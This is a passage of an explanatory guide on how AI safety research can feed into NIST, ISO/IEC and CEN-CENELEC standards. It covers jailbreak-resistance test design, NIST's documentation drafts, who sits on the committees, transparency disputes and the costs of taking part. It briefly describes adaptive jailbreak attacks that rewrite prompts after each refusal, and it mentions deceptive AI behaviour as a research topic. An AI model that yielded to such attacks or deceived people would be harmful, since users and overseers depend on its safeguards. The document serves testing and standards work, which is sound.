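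This assumes that the attempts are independent, which is rarely true of jailbreaks. If a tester builds 300 prompts by putting 10 different questions into each of 30 templates, a model that resists a template once will probably resist it again. With a correlation of 0.5 between prompts that share a template, the 300 attempts give only about as much information as 55 independent ones. Zero successes would then show only that the success rate is below roughly 5%, not below 1%.

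The committee's next draft might read:

"The tester shall draw 300 attacks at random from the set in Annex A and use each once, with the system configured as sold. An attack succeeds if two assessors, working separately with the scoring guide in Annex B, both find that the answer gives usable help with the prohibited task. The system conforms if no attack succeeds. The provider shall report every run of the test."

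A second laboratory could follow this clause, and an assessor could check the result. The clause leaves out long conversations and repeated tries with the same prompt, but a committee could add those in the same style.

The weak point is Annex A. Suppose it lists jailbreak prompts that have circulated online for a year, and the model resists all 300, so it conforms. Another laboratory then uses software that rewrites each prompt after a refusal and tries again, and 15 of its 300 attacks succeed. That is 5%, with an interval of about 3% to 8%, and the model fails badly. The results differ because the laboratories tested the same model against different attackers. Neither made an error, and chance can't explain the gap, because the two intervals don't overlap.

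Mixing the two kinds of attack doesn't solve the problem. If a tenth of the prompts are adaptive, the model's expected rate is about 0.5%, and if half are, it is about 2.5%. Whoever chooses the mix therefore decides whether the model passes, which is the sort of arbitrary choice the Commission's checklist is meant to exclude. To defend one mix, the committee would need evidence about the attacks real users try, or a decision that the system has to withstand the best attacks known.

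Annex A also causes problems whether or not it is published. If the committee prints the attacks, developers can train their models to refuse those and little else. If a testing body keeps them secret, the provider can't run the test itself, although the neutrality principle is supposed to allow that. The committee could instead publish the procedure for generating attacks and have each tester produce a fresh set, but researchers would first have to show that different testers reach similar verdicts with it. Until they do, the clause is safer as a requirement to test and report, with the 1% limit as a recommendation.

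### Sorting a result

A researcher can put these questions to any result before taking it to a committee:

1. Does it describe something that an outsider can observe, in a product or in a procedure the law requires? If not, it is not yet usable.
2. Have several independent groups found that the measurement tracks the harm in question, for the kinds of system the standard covers? If not, it is not yet usable, though a technical report could still describe it.
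3. Would two competent laboratories, with only the written procedure, reach the same verdict on the same system? If not, it is guidance.
4. Could any party to a sale run the test, without data or access that only one organisation holds? If not, it is guidance.
5. Will the procedure still make sense three or four years from now, on systems that don't exist yet? If not, it is guidance, and a technical specification with its early review suits it better than a full standard.
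6. Is there a reason for the pass mark that the people affected could accept? If so, the result can become a requirement with a limit. If not, it can still become a requirement to test and report.

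## How can a safety researcher get work into NIST, ISO/IEC and CEN-CENELEC?

SC 42 and JTC 21 don't accept papers from the public. Once a researcher knows what kind of clause her result could support, she has to join a committee, find someone already on one, or comment on a draft when it opens to outsiders. NIST is easier to reach, since anyone can email it.

| Route | Who can use it | What to submit | When | What happens next |
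|---|---|---|---|---|
| National mirror committee | An expert who lives or works in the country | An application to the national standards body, then comments and draft text | Any time, ideally before a working draft exists | The committee can nominate the expert to an SC 42 or JTC 21 working group |
| Liaison organisation | A non-profit with members in several countries | An application to the committee's secretariat | Any time, but members have to approve it | The organisation appoints experts, who help with drafting but can't vote |
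| Public enquiry | Anyone | Comments on the national body's form | Usually a window of about 12 weeks | The mirror committee decides which comments to send on |
| CEN Workshop Agreement | Any organisation or research project | A project plan, through a national standards body willing to run the workshop | Any time | CEN and CENELEC announce the workshop, and those who join write and approve the text |
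| NIST comment period | Anyone | An email, a letter or a marked-up draft | Before the deadline given in each draft | NIST revises the draft |
| NIST AI consortium | Organisations that sign a research agreement with NIST | Expertise and comments | When NIST admits members | NIST uses the input in its guidance and drafts |
| Government AI safety institute | Research groups with a method or result to share | A test method, data or a joint study | Any time | Institute staff can use it in guidance or take it to their national committee |

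### Joining a committee or commenting on its draft

A researcher who joins her country's mirror committee sees early drafts and has a say in the country's vote. To join, she writes to the manager of the AI committee at her national standards body and explains what she works on. In the United States that committee is INCITS/AI. After following a few drafts, she can ask to be nominated to the working group whose standard she cares about. Membership has costs and confidentiality rules, but outsiders rarely see drafts this early.

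ISO, the IEC and the European committees use a fixed form for comments. It asks for the clause and line number, the type of comment (general, technical or editorial), the comment itself, and a proposed change. The proposed change matters most, because without replacement wording the drafters have no text to adopt.

A researcher could, for example, submit a technical comment on CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), the enquiry draft of the European risk management standard prEN 18228. Its definition of "state of the art" refers to consolidated findings, as ISO's does, and a note adds that the term does not necessarily include research that is still experimental or technologically immature. This is sensible for defences, because otherwise an assessor could demand an unproven safeguard. But a new jailbreak works on a product whether or not the paper describing it is mature, so the comment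 could address that note by proposing an extra sentence: "Published attacks on comparable AI systems are relevant to the identification of hazards, whatever the maturity of the research."

She would send this to her national body, not to JTC 21. The national deadline can fall before the European one, because the mirror committee needs time to sort the comments, so she should ask for the date as soon as the draft appears. It also helps if colleagues in other countries send the same comment, since a committee will find it harder to dismiss a point that several members raise.

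The liaison route suits organisations. ISO generally expects a liaison to be a non-profit with an international membership, and two-thirds of the committee's voting members must approve it. A university laboratory won't qualify, but it can offer its work to an existing liaison, such as MLCommons for benchmarks. The EU also recognises and funds organisations that represent consumers, workers, environmental interests and small businesses in standardisation, and these can be allies on safety questions that affect their members.

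### Workshops and EU support

A research project that wants to publish a method under CEN-CENELEC's name can start a workshop itself. The steps are:

1. The project writes a plan with the scope and timetable, and finds a national standards body to act as secretariat.
2. CEN and CENELEC publish the plan and invite anyone interested to take part.
3. The participants approve the plan at an opening meeting and choose a chair.
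4. They draft the text, often with a round of public comment.
5. When they agree on it, CEN and CENELEC publish it.

EU-funded projects often promise a Workshop Agreement in their grant application so that the budget covers the work. In its 2023 recommendation on a code of practice for standardisation in the European Research Area, the European Commission advises universities and research organisations to consider standards early in a project and to give researchers credit for working on them. The recommendation is not binding, and a researcher whose department gives credit only for papers will gain little from it.

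HSbooster.eu, an EU-funded service that began in 2022, matched projects that applied from the EU's Horizon research programmes with standardisation experts. The experts gave free advice on which committees and documents were relevant. Such advice is most useful before a team designs its experiments, when it can still choose definitions and test conditions that a committee already uses.

### NIST's consortium and the safety institutes

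NIST's AI consortium began in 2024 as part of the US AI Safety Institute. Its members are organisations, which sign a cooperative research agreement. *AI Standards Zero Drafts* (Dunietz) lists four sources of input for NIST's draft standards: the consortium, email, listening sessions organised by outside groups, and a working group that coordinates AI standards. An independent researcher can email NIST straight away or ask a professional society to host a listening session.

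Government AI safety institutes test advanced models and advise their governments. Kristina Fort argued in a 2024 paper, *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards for Frontier AI Safety*, that these institutes are unusually well placed to work on standards because they have technical staff, a mandate to work with other countries, and enough standing to bring companies and researchers together. She proposed three groupings that could run in parallel: the countries that signed the 2024 Seoul Declaration on AI, the same countries together with China, and a group open to all countries.

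Her argument about expertise holds up well, because standards committees are short of people who have tested large models themselves. The institutes' priorities are less dependable. In 2025 the British institute renamed itself the AI Security Institute, the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and both shifted their emphasis towards security. A method for measuring cyber capabilities will probably get more interest there than one for measuring bias. CAISI has the advantage of sitting inside NIST, so a method its staff adopt is already close to the people who write NIST's drafts.

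### The Zero Drafts pilot

NIST launched its Zero Drafts pilot in March 2025 in response to complaints that AI standards take too long and that too few kinds of experts help write them. NIST takes comments on its drafts before the formal process starts, so a researcher can help shape a text without joining a committee.

NIST proposed four topics for its pilot and asked which to take first. It chose to start with documentation of AI datasets and models, and with testing, evaluation, verification and validation. If it extends the pilot, it may return to the other two, which are technical measures against the risks of synthetic content, such as watermarks, and a map of terms for the parts of AI systems.

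NIST published an outline on each topic and took comments on the testing outline until 12 September 2025 and on the documentation outline until 17 October. The US Chamber of Commerce's submission (Richards, 2025) praised the approach as science-based and open to industry expertise. In July 2026 the documentation outline became the pilot's first full draft, *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026). Comments closed on 16 September 2026, and NIST plans a revision, which may be the final one. Researchers who missed the deadline can still write in, because NIST may use late input when it takes part in the later standards process, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial “Zero Draft” for AI Documentation* (2026).

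When NIST updated its project page on 30 July 2026, the testing topic still had only an outline, more than ten months after comments on it closed.

The final documentation text will go to INCITS/AI, which has to propose it to SC 42, and SC 42 then has to accept it as a project. From that point NIST expects to be "just one voice among many", and it doesn't plan to maintain the document. If SC 42 accepted the project in mid-2027 and took ISO's usual 18 to 36 months, the standard would appear between the end of 2028 and mid-2030. The pilot is meant to shorten this process, since a mature draft could skip some of the early stages. A researcher who cares about a particular field in the template may have to defend it twice, first to NIST and later in SC 42.

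NIST accepts comments in almost any form and especially welcomes replacement text. All submissions become part of the public record, and anyone who uses an AI assistant to prepare one should disclose it. Small points can be worth sending. In the model template's default profile, for example, version information is "conditionally required", and the draft refers readers to fields 1.7.1 and 1.7.3 for the conditions. But field 1.7.1 is the model's download address, and field 1.7.3 doesn't exist. The nearby fields for version number and release date are only conditionally recommended. A developer therefore can't tell when it has to state which version of a model a document covers, and a safety test is of little use if nobody knows which version the tester used.

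### What the documentation draft asks for

The draft has three layers. The first is general advice on documentation, such as keeping it correct, up to date and understandable to its intended readers. The second is a set of templates with broad fields, seven for a dataset and eight for a model. The third is "profiles", which add detail and stricter rules for particular uses. NIST supplies a default profile for datasets and another for models.

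In its *Extended Outline* (2025), NIST proposed that organisations "should" provide every field, and asked commenters how strict to make the templates. The July draft makes one field in each template mandatory and leaves most of the rest optional.

| | Outline, September 2025 | Draft, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Broad fields | Recommended throughout | Identifying details required; governance recommended, as is the origin of a dataset; everything else optional |
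| Results of model evaluations | Recommended, as one of the eight broad fields | Optional in the template, recommended in the default profile |
| Evaluation by outside parties | No field of its own | An optional field, which can include the kind of access the testers had |
| Uncertainty of results | Part of the field for metrics | Its own optional field |
| Interpretability | Under governance | Under model design, optional |
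| Profiles | A suggestion | Anyone may write one |

Under the basic template, a developer could therefore truthfully claim conformity with a page that only identifies a model. The default profile calls for more, such as a short description and, if outsiders can use the model under specific terms, its licence, but it doesn't require evaluation results either.

The default profile for datasets requires an analysis of risks and impacts if people have publicly documented harm from the dataset or similar ones. For models, the analysis is only recommended under the same condition. Amironesei and Dunietz don't explain the difference, and a model that has already caused harm seems to need the analysis at least as much.

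The new fields for outside evaluation and for uncertainty are more encouraging, because readers need this information to judge a safety claim. But NIST doesn't link its changes to particular comments, so commenters can't show from the draft that their submissions produced a change.

Profiles may be the best opening for safety researchers. Any interested party can write one, and a profile can make an optional field mandatory but can't relax a requirement. A safety institute and a few research groups could write a profile for large language models that requires jailbreak results with confidence intervals, a risk analysis, and a statement of what access outside testers had. They wouldn't need a vote, and a developer that claimed to conform would have to name the profile it followed. Developers could ignore the profile, though, unless a customer or certification scheme required it.

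The draft covers datasets and models but not whole AI systems, because NIST considers the documentation of systems less mature and has left it to future work. A filter that blocks dangerous answers therefore falls outside the draft, although it may matter more to users' safety than anything in the model's training. According to CADE Project's *The Center for Democracy & Technology calls for stronger system-level guidance*, the Center, a US advocacy group, objected that many of the most serious risks come from the way components interact. It pointed to several research frameworks for documenting systems, but also described the field as "emerging". NIST largely agrees, so the disagreement is about whether an emerging field is ready for a standard. NIST has asked reviewers how it could include components such as filters without covering entire systems, which is a narrower and more useful question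 for researchers to answer.

### How model cards and datasheets shaped the draft

The documentation draft draws heavily on two research proposals. In 2018 Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed "datasheets for datasets", in which a dataset's creators would answer questions about why they made it, what it contains, how they collected and cleaned it, what it is suitable for, and who will maintain it. In 2019 Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed "model cards", short documents that accompany a model and record its intended use, performance and limitations (as summarised in *TechOps*, 2025). They also wanted developers to report results separately for different groups of people, because a good average can hide poor performance for some groups.

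NIST hasn't yet filled in the draft's bibliography, so the link is inferred from close similarities. The dataset template has fields for composition, intended use and maintenance, as datasheets do. The outline's detailed model template opened with "Model Details" and included "Quantitative Analyses", both headings from the 2019 paper. The July draft renamed the opening field but kept out-of-scope uses and results broken down by group. *Toward Reusability of AI Models Using Dynamic Updates of AI Documentation* (Bajcsy and Keyrouz, 2026) also places datasheets and model cards among the earlier templates in this field.

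NIST's template lost some of the original purpose of model cards and datasheets. Mitchell and colleagues included a section on ethical considerations in the model card. The template has no direct counterpart, although its fields on risk and consultation cover part of it. The outline listed the motivation for creating a dataset, which is the first topic in a datasheet, but the July draft dropped it. Breaking results down by group was central to the model card, but in the template it is one possibility within an optional field.

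It also took seven or eight years, during which the ideas spread well beyond their authors. Hugging Face, the largest public collection of AI models, made model cards a routine part of publishing a model. By the time NIST looked for a topic with enough science behind it, developers had plenty of experience with such documents. A new evaluation method with one paper and no users is far from having that much science and experience behind it.

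Bajcsy and Keyrouz counted about 2.3 million models on Hugging Face in December 2025, roughly a third of which had no documentation file. They collected the 1.58 million files that did exist and compared their headings and words with NIST's September templates, to keep the templates in line with what developers write. They also looked at whether better-documented models get more use. In a sample of 16 model cards, they saw no relationship between the complexity of a card's headings and the model's number of downloads, though 16 cards examined by eye can't settle the question.

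The proposal to update templates from popular practice is risky for safety work because it uses "best practices" to mean common ones. If few developers write about dangerous capabilities, a template based on common practice won't include them. Safety researchers would do better to send NIST examples of completed fields, which it has requested, than to wait for their preferred headings to become popular.

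### The outline on testing

In the testing outline, NIST proposes separating verification, which checks whether a system meets its specification, from validation, which checks whether it suits its intended use. A medical chatbot could pass verification by refusing every forbidden request on a list, yet fail validation because nurses phrase questions in ways its designers never considered.

The body of the document would also cover how an organisation sets its objectives and makes them measurable. NIST gives the example of a company that wants to assess a system's security but examines only the model, overlooking the infrastructure around it. NIST also wants to avoid AI researchers' inconsistent use of some terms, such as "red teaming".

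Evaluation researchers have the clearest opportunity in the second appendix, a catalogue of current methods. NIST plans to describe each method's inputs and outputs, where it applies, and its strengths and weaknesses. One such weakness is contamination, which happens when test questions leak into a model's training data. A team that has developed a test for deceptive answers, for example, could write an entry in that format and submit it. The entry would not be binding, but a later standard could draw on it.

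### Two small organisations inside the committees

The AI Standards Lab, a small non-profit, specialises in turning safety research into text that a committee can use, a process it calls distilling. Committee members seldom have time to read hundreds of papers on how models fail, and most papers don't contain anything like a clause. The lab's contributors read the papers and rewrite the findings in neutral language for standards work.

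Its best-known public product is a 2024 catalogue by Rokas Gipiškis and colleagues, *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards for General-Purpose AI Systems*. It describes ways such systems can cause harm during development, training and use, and measures that might reduce the risk. The contributors avoided tying it to any particular law and released it into the public domain, so a committee can copy passages without asking permission.

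The catalogue is of limited use to JTC 21 as source material because it covers general-purpose AI, while the Commission's current request concerns high-risk systems. It also lists possible hazards without explaining how a provider can show that it has dealt with them, so it fits more easily into an informative annex than into a requirement.

SaferAI, a non-profit based in Paris, took a more direct role. Its standards lead, James Gealy, co-leads the work on prEN 18228, the AI Act's risk management standard, and edits an SC 42 specification on benchmarking and red-teaming. Project leaders prepare drafts, chair discussions and propose answers to comments, so they have more influence over wording than ordinary experts do. They can't simply write in their organisation's views, because the other experts and the national members still have to accept the text.

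### What can be traced in prEN 18228

JTC 21 sent prEN 18228 to enquiry in May 2026. The draft runs to about 70 pages and requires providers to identify hazards, estimate and evaluate the risks, control them, and keep monitoring the system after sale. It defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, and covers harm to health, safety and fundamental rights. Providers have to set objective criteria for acceptable risk, but CEN-CENELEC do not specify the levels, so two companies selling similar recruitment tools could set different limits and both conform.

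The European AI draft draws most clearly on ISO 14971, the risk management standard for medical devices. The draft cites ISO 14971 as the source of a definition, and much of its structure closely follows that standard, from management responsibilities and staff competence at the beginning to the collection and review of information after a product goes on sale. The draft adds a longer treatment of what counts as acceptable risk, a clause on testing, and an annex on fundamental rights.

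Some of the additions match what safety organisations have argued for. In a 2025 framework for advanced AI, SaferAI's Siméon Campos and colleagues urged developers to decide in advance how much risk they would tolerate, and prEN 18228 requires something similar. But the drafters could have arrived at this requirement without SaferAI, because Article 9 of the AI Act already requires the remaining risk to be acceptable and ISO 14971 makes manufacturers set criteria for acceptable risk.

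The same uncertainty applies to the AI Standards Lab. Material from a catalogue of risk sources would most obviously go in the informative annex, which gives examples of hazards and the harm they could lead to. But any committee writing this standard would have needed such a list, so the annex doesn't prove that the committee used the Lab's work.

Even a short note in a draft can matter. The AI Act requires providers to consider "reasonably foreseeable misuse", and its definition doesn't mention intent. JTC 21's drafters added a note that such misuse "can be intentional or unintentional". That would make it hard for a provider to exclude deliberate jailbreaking from its risk analysis as the user's fault. The draft doesn't show who proposed the note.

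As is normal, the foreword credits JTC 21 as a whole, with Danish Standards as its secretariat, and names none of the experts. The records that would link a proposal to a sentence in the standard, such as the committee's tables of responses to comments, circulate only among its members. Outsiders can confirm that Gealy had a leading role, but they have to rely on participants' own accounts of how their work affected particular clauses. A safety organisation that expects to report to a funder should therefore keep dated copies of its proposals and note which ones the committee accepted, as far as the confidentiality rules allow.

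## Who sits on the committees, and what does joining cost a researcher?

A safety researcher who joins an AI standards committee will probably find that most of the other members work for companies or advise them. Public membership lists show this for several national committees. For JTC 21, two counts from early 2025 give opposite results, and neither covers all the members.

### Two counts of JTC 21

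CEN and CENELEC don't publish the names of JTC 21's experts, so Corporate Europe Observatory, a Brussels group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, compiled its own list for *Bias baked in* (2025). It searched LinkedIn for people who mentioned JTC 21, then added others whom posts or conference profiles described as members. Of the 143 people it found, 54 worked for companies and 24 for consultancies, together 55%. Another 23 (16%) came from universities and think tanks, and 13 (9%) from civil society. The remaining 29 (20%) were outside these groups.

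The European Commission described the experts' backgrounds differently in its February 2026 reply to the Ombudsman. It cited a questionnaire that JTC 21's task group on inclusiveness sent to the experts on 14 March 2025, and said the results showed that civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of them. The Commission did not give the number of replies or the size of each group, and said it has no official statistics. Only people with a login to CEN-CENELEC's platform can see the full results.

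Two months before the questionnaire, the European Commission had accepted that industry was the majority, in its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) of 8 January, as quoted by Corporate Europe Observatory. JTC 21's membership is unlikely to have changed that much by March, so the difference probably comes from different ways of counting.

How consultants are classified could explain the whole difference between the questionnaire results and Corporate Europe Observatory's count. A self-employed consultant might truthfully tick "independent" on a questionnaire, but the Observatory grouped consultants with industry. If 7 of the 24 consultants in its sample had called themselves independent, and the 29 people it did not place worked for public bodies or similar organisations, the sample would have a majority outside industry, by 72 to 71.

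Members missing from the campaigners' count could also explain it. The Commission told the campaigners that JTC 21 had more than 200 experts, and *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, puts it at more than 300. If there were 300, the campaigners missed 157. Companies and consultancies would then be a minority of the committee if they employed no more than 71 (45%) of the missing members. Consultants have a commercial reason to advertise their membership and civil servants don't, although Corporate Europe Observatory saw no reason to expect bias in who mentions JTC 21 online.

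The questionnaire has a similar weakness. Suppose 165 of 300 experts worked for companies or consultancies. If 40% of them replied, along with 60% of everyone else, the results would show 66 people from industry and 81 from elsewhere. Industry would appear to hold about 45% of the seats when it actually held 55%.

Settling the matter would require a register of all the experts, their employers and, for consultants, the clients who pay for their committee work. The platform records only which national standards body appointed each expert. A breakdown by working group would also help, because the total could be balanced even if nearly everyone in one group works for a company.

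### National committees and the people who do the work

The evidence is firmer for the national mirror committees. A few of them publish their members, so anyone can check Corporate Europe Observatory's counts.

| Committee | Members counted | Companies and industry | Academia | Civil society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JTC 21 (partial list) | 143 | 55%, including consultancies | 16% | 9% |
| France (AFNOR) | Not given | More than half | 18% | 4% |
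| United Kingdom (BSI) | 89 | More than half | One in five | 2 people |
| Netherlands | 52 | 30 people (58%) | Not given | Fewer organisations than Philips has branches on the committee |

Academics are fairly well represented on the committees in France and Britain. Civil society has few representatives in all three countries, so when members dispute how much harm people should accept, few of them will usually speak for those people.

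Large American technology companies have fewer representatives than the phrase "Big Tech dominance" suggests. Of the 54 company representatives in the JTC 21 sample, nearly a quarter worked for US firms and more than half were European. The US firms had about 13 people, the same number as civil society. The case that these firms dominate therefore depends on how they take part rather than on how many people they send.

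A company with offices in several countries can join several national bodies and send an expert through each. An anonymous expert described a meeting where people from seven countries made similar points, and it then emerged that "they all have the same line manager". Camille Dornier, who followed JTC 21 for the European consumer organisation BEUC, also saw experts from different countries defend each other's comments on behalf of one company. In a working group, where experts don't vote as countries, this can make one company's view look like an international consensus.

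Large companies also take on organisational work. Microsoft employees regularly headed at least three national delegations, and the company co-hosted JTC 21's plenary in its Dublin office in February 2024. Amazon sponsored the plenary in Turin that November. A head of delegation must present the position the national committee agreed, not the company's. But someone who attends everything and knows the rules has many chances to shape that position before the committee settles it.

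Most of this comes from interviews with just over ten people chosen by a campaign group, several of whom were anonymous. Sebastian Hallensleben, then JTC 21's chair, said on the record that large corporations typically have more resources than non-profits, and that global companies want European standards to stay close to international ones.

There is also evidence that companies do not fully control the committees. Small Business Standards, which represents small firms, leads the working group on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) leads the task group on inclusiveness. Civil society participants told Corporate Europe Observatory that they were making a difference in working groups.

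An officer of one national AI committee estimated that about twenty people follow the work and at most five write the standards. If so, a researcher who regularly attends and brings usable text could have far more influence than one seat in ninety suggests. The shortage of active members also helps large companies.

### Does it matter who attends?

JTC 21's dispute over ISO/IEC 42001 is a useful test because two committees with different members considered much the same material. SC 42 wrote the standard, with Marta Janczarski, a Microsoft employee, as editor. According to an expert who sat on both committees, American companies then pushed for it to become the quality management standard for the AI Act. Janczarski also edited that item in JTC 21.

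Other experts objected that ISO/IEC 42001 concerned an organisation's processes, while the Act concerned products. They also objected to the standard's idea of risk, which would have let a company weigh harm to people's rights against its own opportunities and profit. JTC 21 agreed to review the standard line by line and depart from it where the Act required. The argument delayed the start of the work by more than a year.

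The same expert said that nobody had challenged the definition in SC 42 until the question came up in JTC 21. This suggests that who took part mattered, but the purpose had also changed. SC 42 was writing a voluntary standard, whereas JTC 21 had to satisfy a law, and the Commission had judged ISO/IEC 42001 unsuitable. Without the legal requirement, the objectors might have lost.

A better test would be to sort the comments on one draft by the kind of organisation that sent them and compare how often the committee accepted each group's comments. A researcher would need the committee's comment tables and the affiliations of its experts, neither of which is public.

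European drafters often start from an international text, even when they are writing Europe's own standard. More than a third of the standards that JTC 21 was developing in late 2024 were highly similar to ISO/IEC documents. Corporate Europe Observatory found named editors for seven of those documents, and six of those editors worked for companies. A researcher who joins only the European committee may therefore arrive after others have chosen the terms.

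### The case for industry expertise

The European Commission argues that turning legal duties into technical specifications requires people who know how companies build AI. Companies are also the main users of the standards, so a committee without them might write rules that no one can apply. These are good reasons for companies to take part, but they don't settle how many seats companies should have or justify hiding from the public who employs the experts.

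Corporate Europe Observatory had proposed rules like those for the Commission's own expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. The Commission replied that this would exclude every company that sells AI systems. That is a strong objection to banning conflicts of interest, but disclosure would exclude nobody, because a Microsoft engineer could keep drafting with her employer listed beside her name. The Commission said only of disclosure that it would have to assess the effect on CEN-CENELEC's business model.

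Industry expertise also has limits, because an engineer has no special authority on how much bias job applicants should tolerate. Before the Act was final, Christine Galvagna of the Ada Lovelace Institute argued in *Inclusive AI governance* (2023) that standards bodies seem to lack both the expertise and the legitimacy to interpret fundamental rights.

*Standardised bias?*, an article on the European standards bodies, describes the resulting dilemma. The experts lack the authority to decide such questions themselves, but if they wait for people with opposed interests to agree, they may never finish, especially while the science of detecting bias is unsettled. More seats for civil society would ease the problem of authority but could slow agreement.

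### The Ombudsman's inquiry

In May 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory asked the Commission for the affiliations of JTC 21's experts and for the agendas and minutes of one of its working groups. The Commission answered in August that its digital department did not receive the agendas and minutes directly and held no documents showing affiliations. Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman instead of asking the Commission to review its answer.

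The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, opened an inquiry on 26 September 2025 with a letter to the Commission's president, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*. She pointed out that the Commission had denied responsibility for the standards' content and for how CEN and CENELEC produce them, which was hard to reconcile with the case law. In *James Elliott Construction*, the Court of Justice had relied on the Commission's detailed monitoring of that work. She asked thirteen questions and requested documents, including a list of JTC 21's members and their affiliations.

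In its February 2026 reply, the Commission accepted that it has to monitor the process and check the results, but maintained that CEN and CENELEC are private bodies whose organisation and procedures are internal matters. It also explained that JTC 21's papers are on CEN-CENELEC's platform, and that five officials from the unit that follows the work have access to the JTC 21 folders. Officials can thus apparently read papers that the Commission doesn't consider itself to hold.

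Anjinho, the European Ombudsman, found the reply helpful on monitoring and on efforts to include more people, but not on transparency. In her letter of 30 April 2026, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she asked for a meeting before 16 June. She wanted to know whether the Commission had any legal means of making CEN and CENELEC more open, and how it would handle requests for their documents.

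The European Ombudsman announced the outcome on 27 November 2026 in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). She addressed the request to the Commission, although it concerns the conduct of the organisations that write the standards. She can't force an EU institution to comply, so the result depends on what the Commission does next.

The Commission may be able to act on part of this without a new law, because its standardisation request already obliges CEN and CENELEC to report every six months on how they have ensured appropriate representation. The Commission could ask for figures by type of employer in those reports and publish those figures without naming anyone.

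### Free access to the finished text

Standards bodies earn money by selling their documents, so a researcher may have to pay to read the standards she wants to improve. The EU Court of Justice limited this for harmonised standards on 5 March 2024, in a case that the non-profits Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know brought against the Commission. It held that harmonised standards are part of EU law, so an overriding public interest justified disclosing the ones the groups had requested.

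In the Commission's view, a standard becomes part of EU law only when the Official Journal cites it. The Journal cited EN 18286 in October 2026, so by that reasoning the Commission now has to disclose the text to people who ask for it. The ruling doesn't cover ordinary international standards such as ISO 9001, so someone comparing EN 18286 with its sources may still have to buy the sources.

The Commission and the Ombudsman disagree about access to drafts, minutes and lists of participants. The Commission says that the ruling gives no reason to release them because they are not law, and that it must refuse access to protect CEN-CENELEC's commercial interests. The Ombudsman noted that the Court had not decided whether the public interest extends to them. The commercial argument is plausible for a late draft, which some customers might use instead of buying the standard, but it is much weaker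 for a list of participants, which is no substitute for a standard.

### Fees, hours and travel

Each national standards body sets its own terms for joining. Dornier describes membership fees as normally required to join a national delegation, and Corporate Europe Observatory calls the fees at some organisations steep. A multinational can easily pay them in several countries. A researcher should ask her national body what it charges universities, and whether the fee covers both the SC 42 and JTC 21 committees, before she budgets for membership in a grant application.

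The time is likely to be a bigger burden than the fee. A researcher who spent four hours a week reading drafts, writing comments and attending calls would put in about 700 hours over the 41 months that EN 18286 took from request to citation. That is more than four months of full-time work. Following the whole programme would take more than four hours a week. Natalia Giorgi of ETUC says that taking part in the meetings and consolidating her members' feedback is a full-time job.

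Newcomers also lose time at the start. One expert from a non-profit said it took nine months to get access to the documents. A researcher on a two-year grant who waited that long would spend more than a third of it unable to read a draft. This may be an extreme case, but it is a good reason to apply for membership before the funding begins.

Experts typically pay for their own travel and hotels. Two plenary meetings a year, as in 2024, would mean about seven trips over those 41 months, though an expert who only drafts in a working group may not need to attend the plenaries. Following SC 42 as well adds a second set of meetings, and Dornier estimated that doing so would double the resources a consumer group needs.

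On 30 September 2025 the technical board postponed all new JTC 21 projects that were not part of the Commission's request, according to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). The pause was to last until the public enquiry on the requested standards was complete, and each working group had to finish dealing with its comments before starting anything new. Researchers who wanted a standard on a new topic, such as deceptive behaviour in AI agents, would have had to wait or work through a different body.

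### Copyright and confidentiality

Under CEN-CENELEC's copyright policy, experts assign the exploitation rights in their contributions to CEN and CENELEC, for the benefit of the national bodies that sell the standards. Experts can keep using their own material as long as this doesn't harm the exploitation of the shared text.

A researcher who contributes the scoring guide from her jailbreak test can probably still publish a paper about it. If the guide becomes an annex to a paid standard, it is less clear whether she can put the same wording on a free website. If her university or co-authors own part of the rights, she may not be able to assign them at all. The simplest precaution is to publish the guide first, under a licence that allows commercial reuse, and to get her co-authors' agreement before she submits it.

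Confidentiality is harder to work around. Under the internal regulations, members should not share working documents outside the participating bodies. If a researcher runs a test from a working draft and finds that an unsafe model passes, she can tell the committee, but she can't publish a paper that quotes the clause and shows how it fails. She could describe the weakness of that kind of test without mentioning the draft. She could also wait for the public enquiry, but her paper would then probably appear too late to change that version.

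CEN-CENELEC's code of conduct limits when participants may reveal each other's identity or affiliation. Corporate Europe Observatory quotes it as forbidding this, but the European Commission quotes a longer passage that applies the ban only to the use of information that participants received and that is not in the official minutes. The passage also allows disclosure with consent. This resembles the common rule that people may repeat what they heard at a meeting but not who said it. The code doesn't obviously prevent CEN-CENELEC from publishing a list of members who agree to be on it. Some experts read the code more strictly, and one told Corporate Europe Observatory that he or she couldn't even discuss who was on the committee.

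Committee work takes a lot of time, and under these rules it does little for an academic career. A published standard doesn't name its drafters, so nobody can cite them for it, and confidentiality prevents them from describing much of what they did. A doctoral student could spend 700 hours on a standard and have no publication to show for it. Even if she writes a separate paper on the test method, she may finish her degree before the committee finishes the standard.

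### Who gets help with the costs

Lawyers call the four interest groups that the EU funds to take part in standardisation "Annex III organisations", after the annex to the EU's standardisation regulation that sets the criteria. The European Commission gives these yearly averages:

| Organisation | Represents | EU funding a year | Part in JTC 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Business Standards (SBS) | Small and medium-sized firms | €1.65 million | Leads the working group on risk and quality management |
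| ANEC | Consumers | €1.37 million | Has experts in every working group |
| ECOS | Environmental interests | €833,000 | Mostly follows the work from a distance |
| ETUC | Workers | €366,000 | Leads the task group on inclusiveness |

The total is about €4.2 million, and it covers standards on every subject, not only AI. If ETUC spent its whole grant on staff at €90,000 a year each, it could employ four people to follow every European standard that affects workers. The Commission's evaluation of the system, published in June 2025, found that EU funding offsets most of these organisations' costs, but that they still struggle with the length of the process, the cost of taking part and a lack of people with the right skills. They have no vote, and their status doesn't automatically admit them to ISO or the IEC.

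None of the four represents researchers. A safety researcher can still offer them evidence, and ANEC is a natural partner on consumer chatbots, but she would be supporting their priorities. The EU-funded StandICT project has offered fellowships to individual European experts who work on digital standards. A fellowship can pay for time that a university wouldn't, but it is less useful if it ends before the drafting does.

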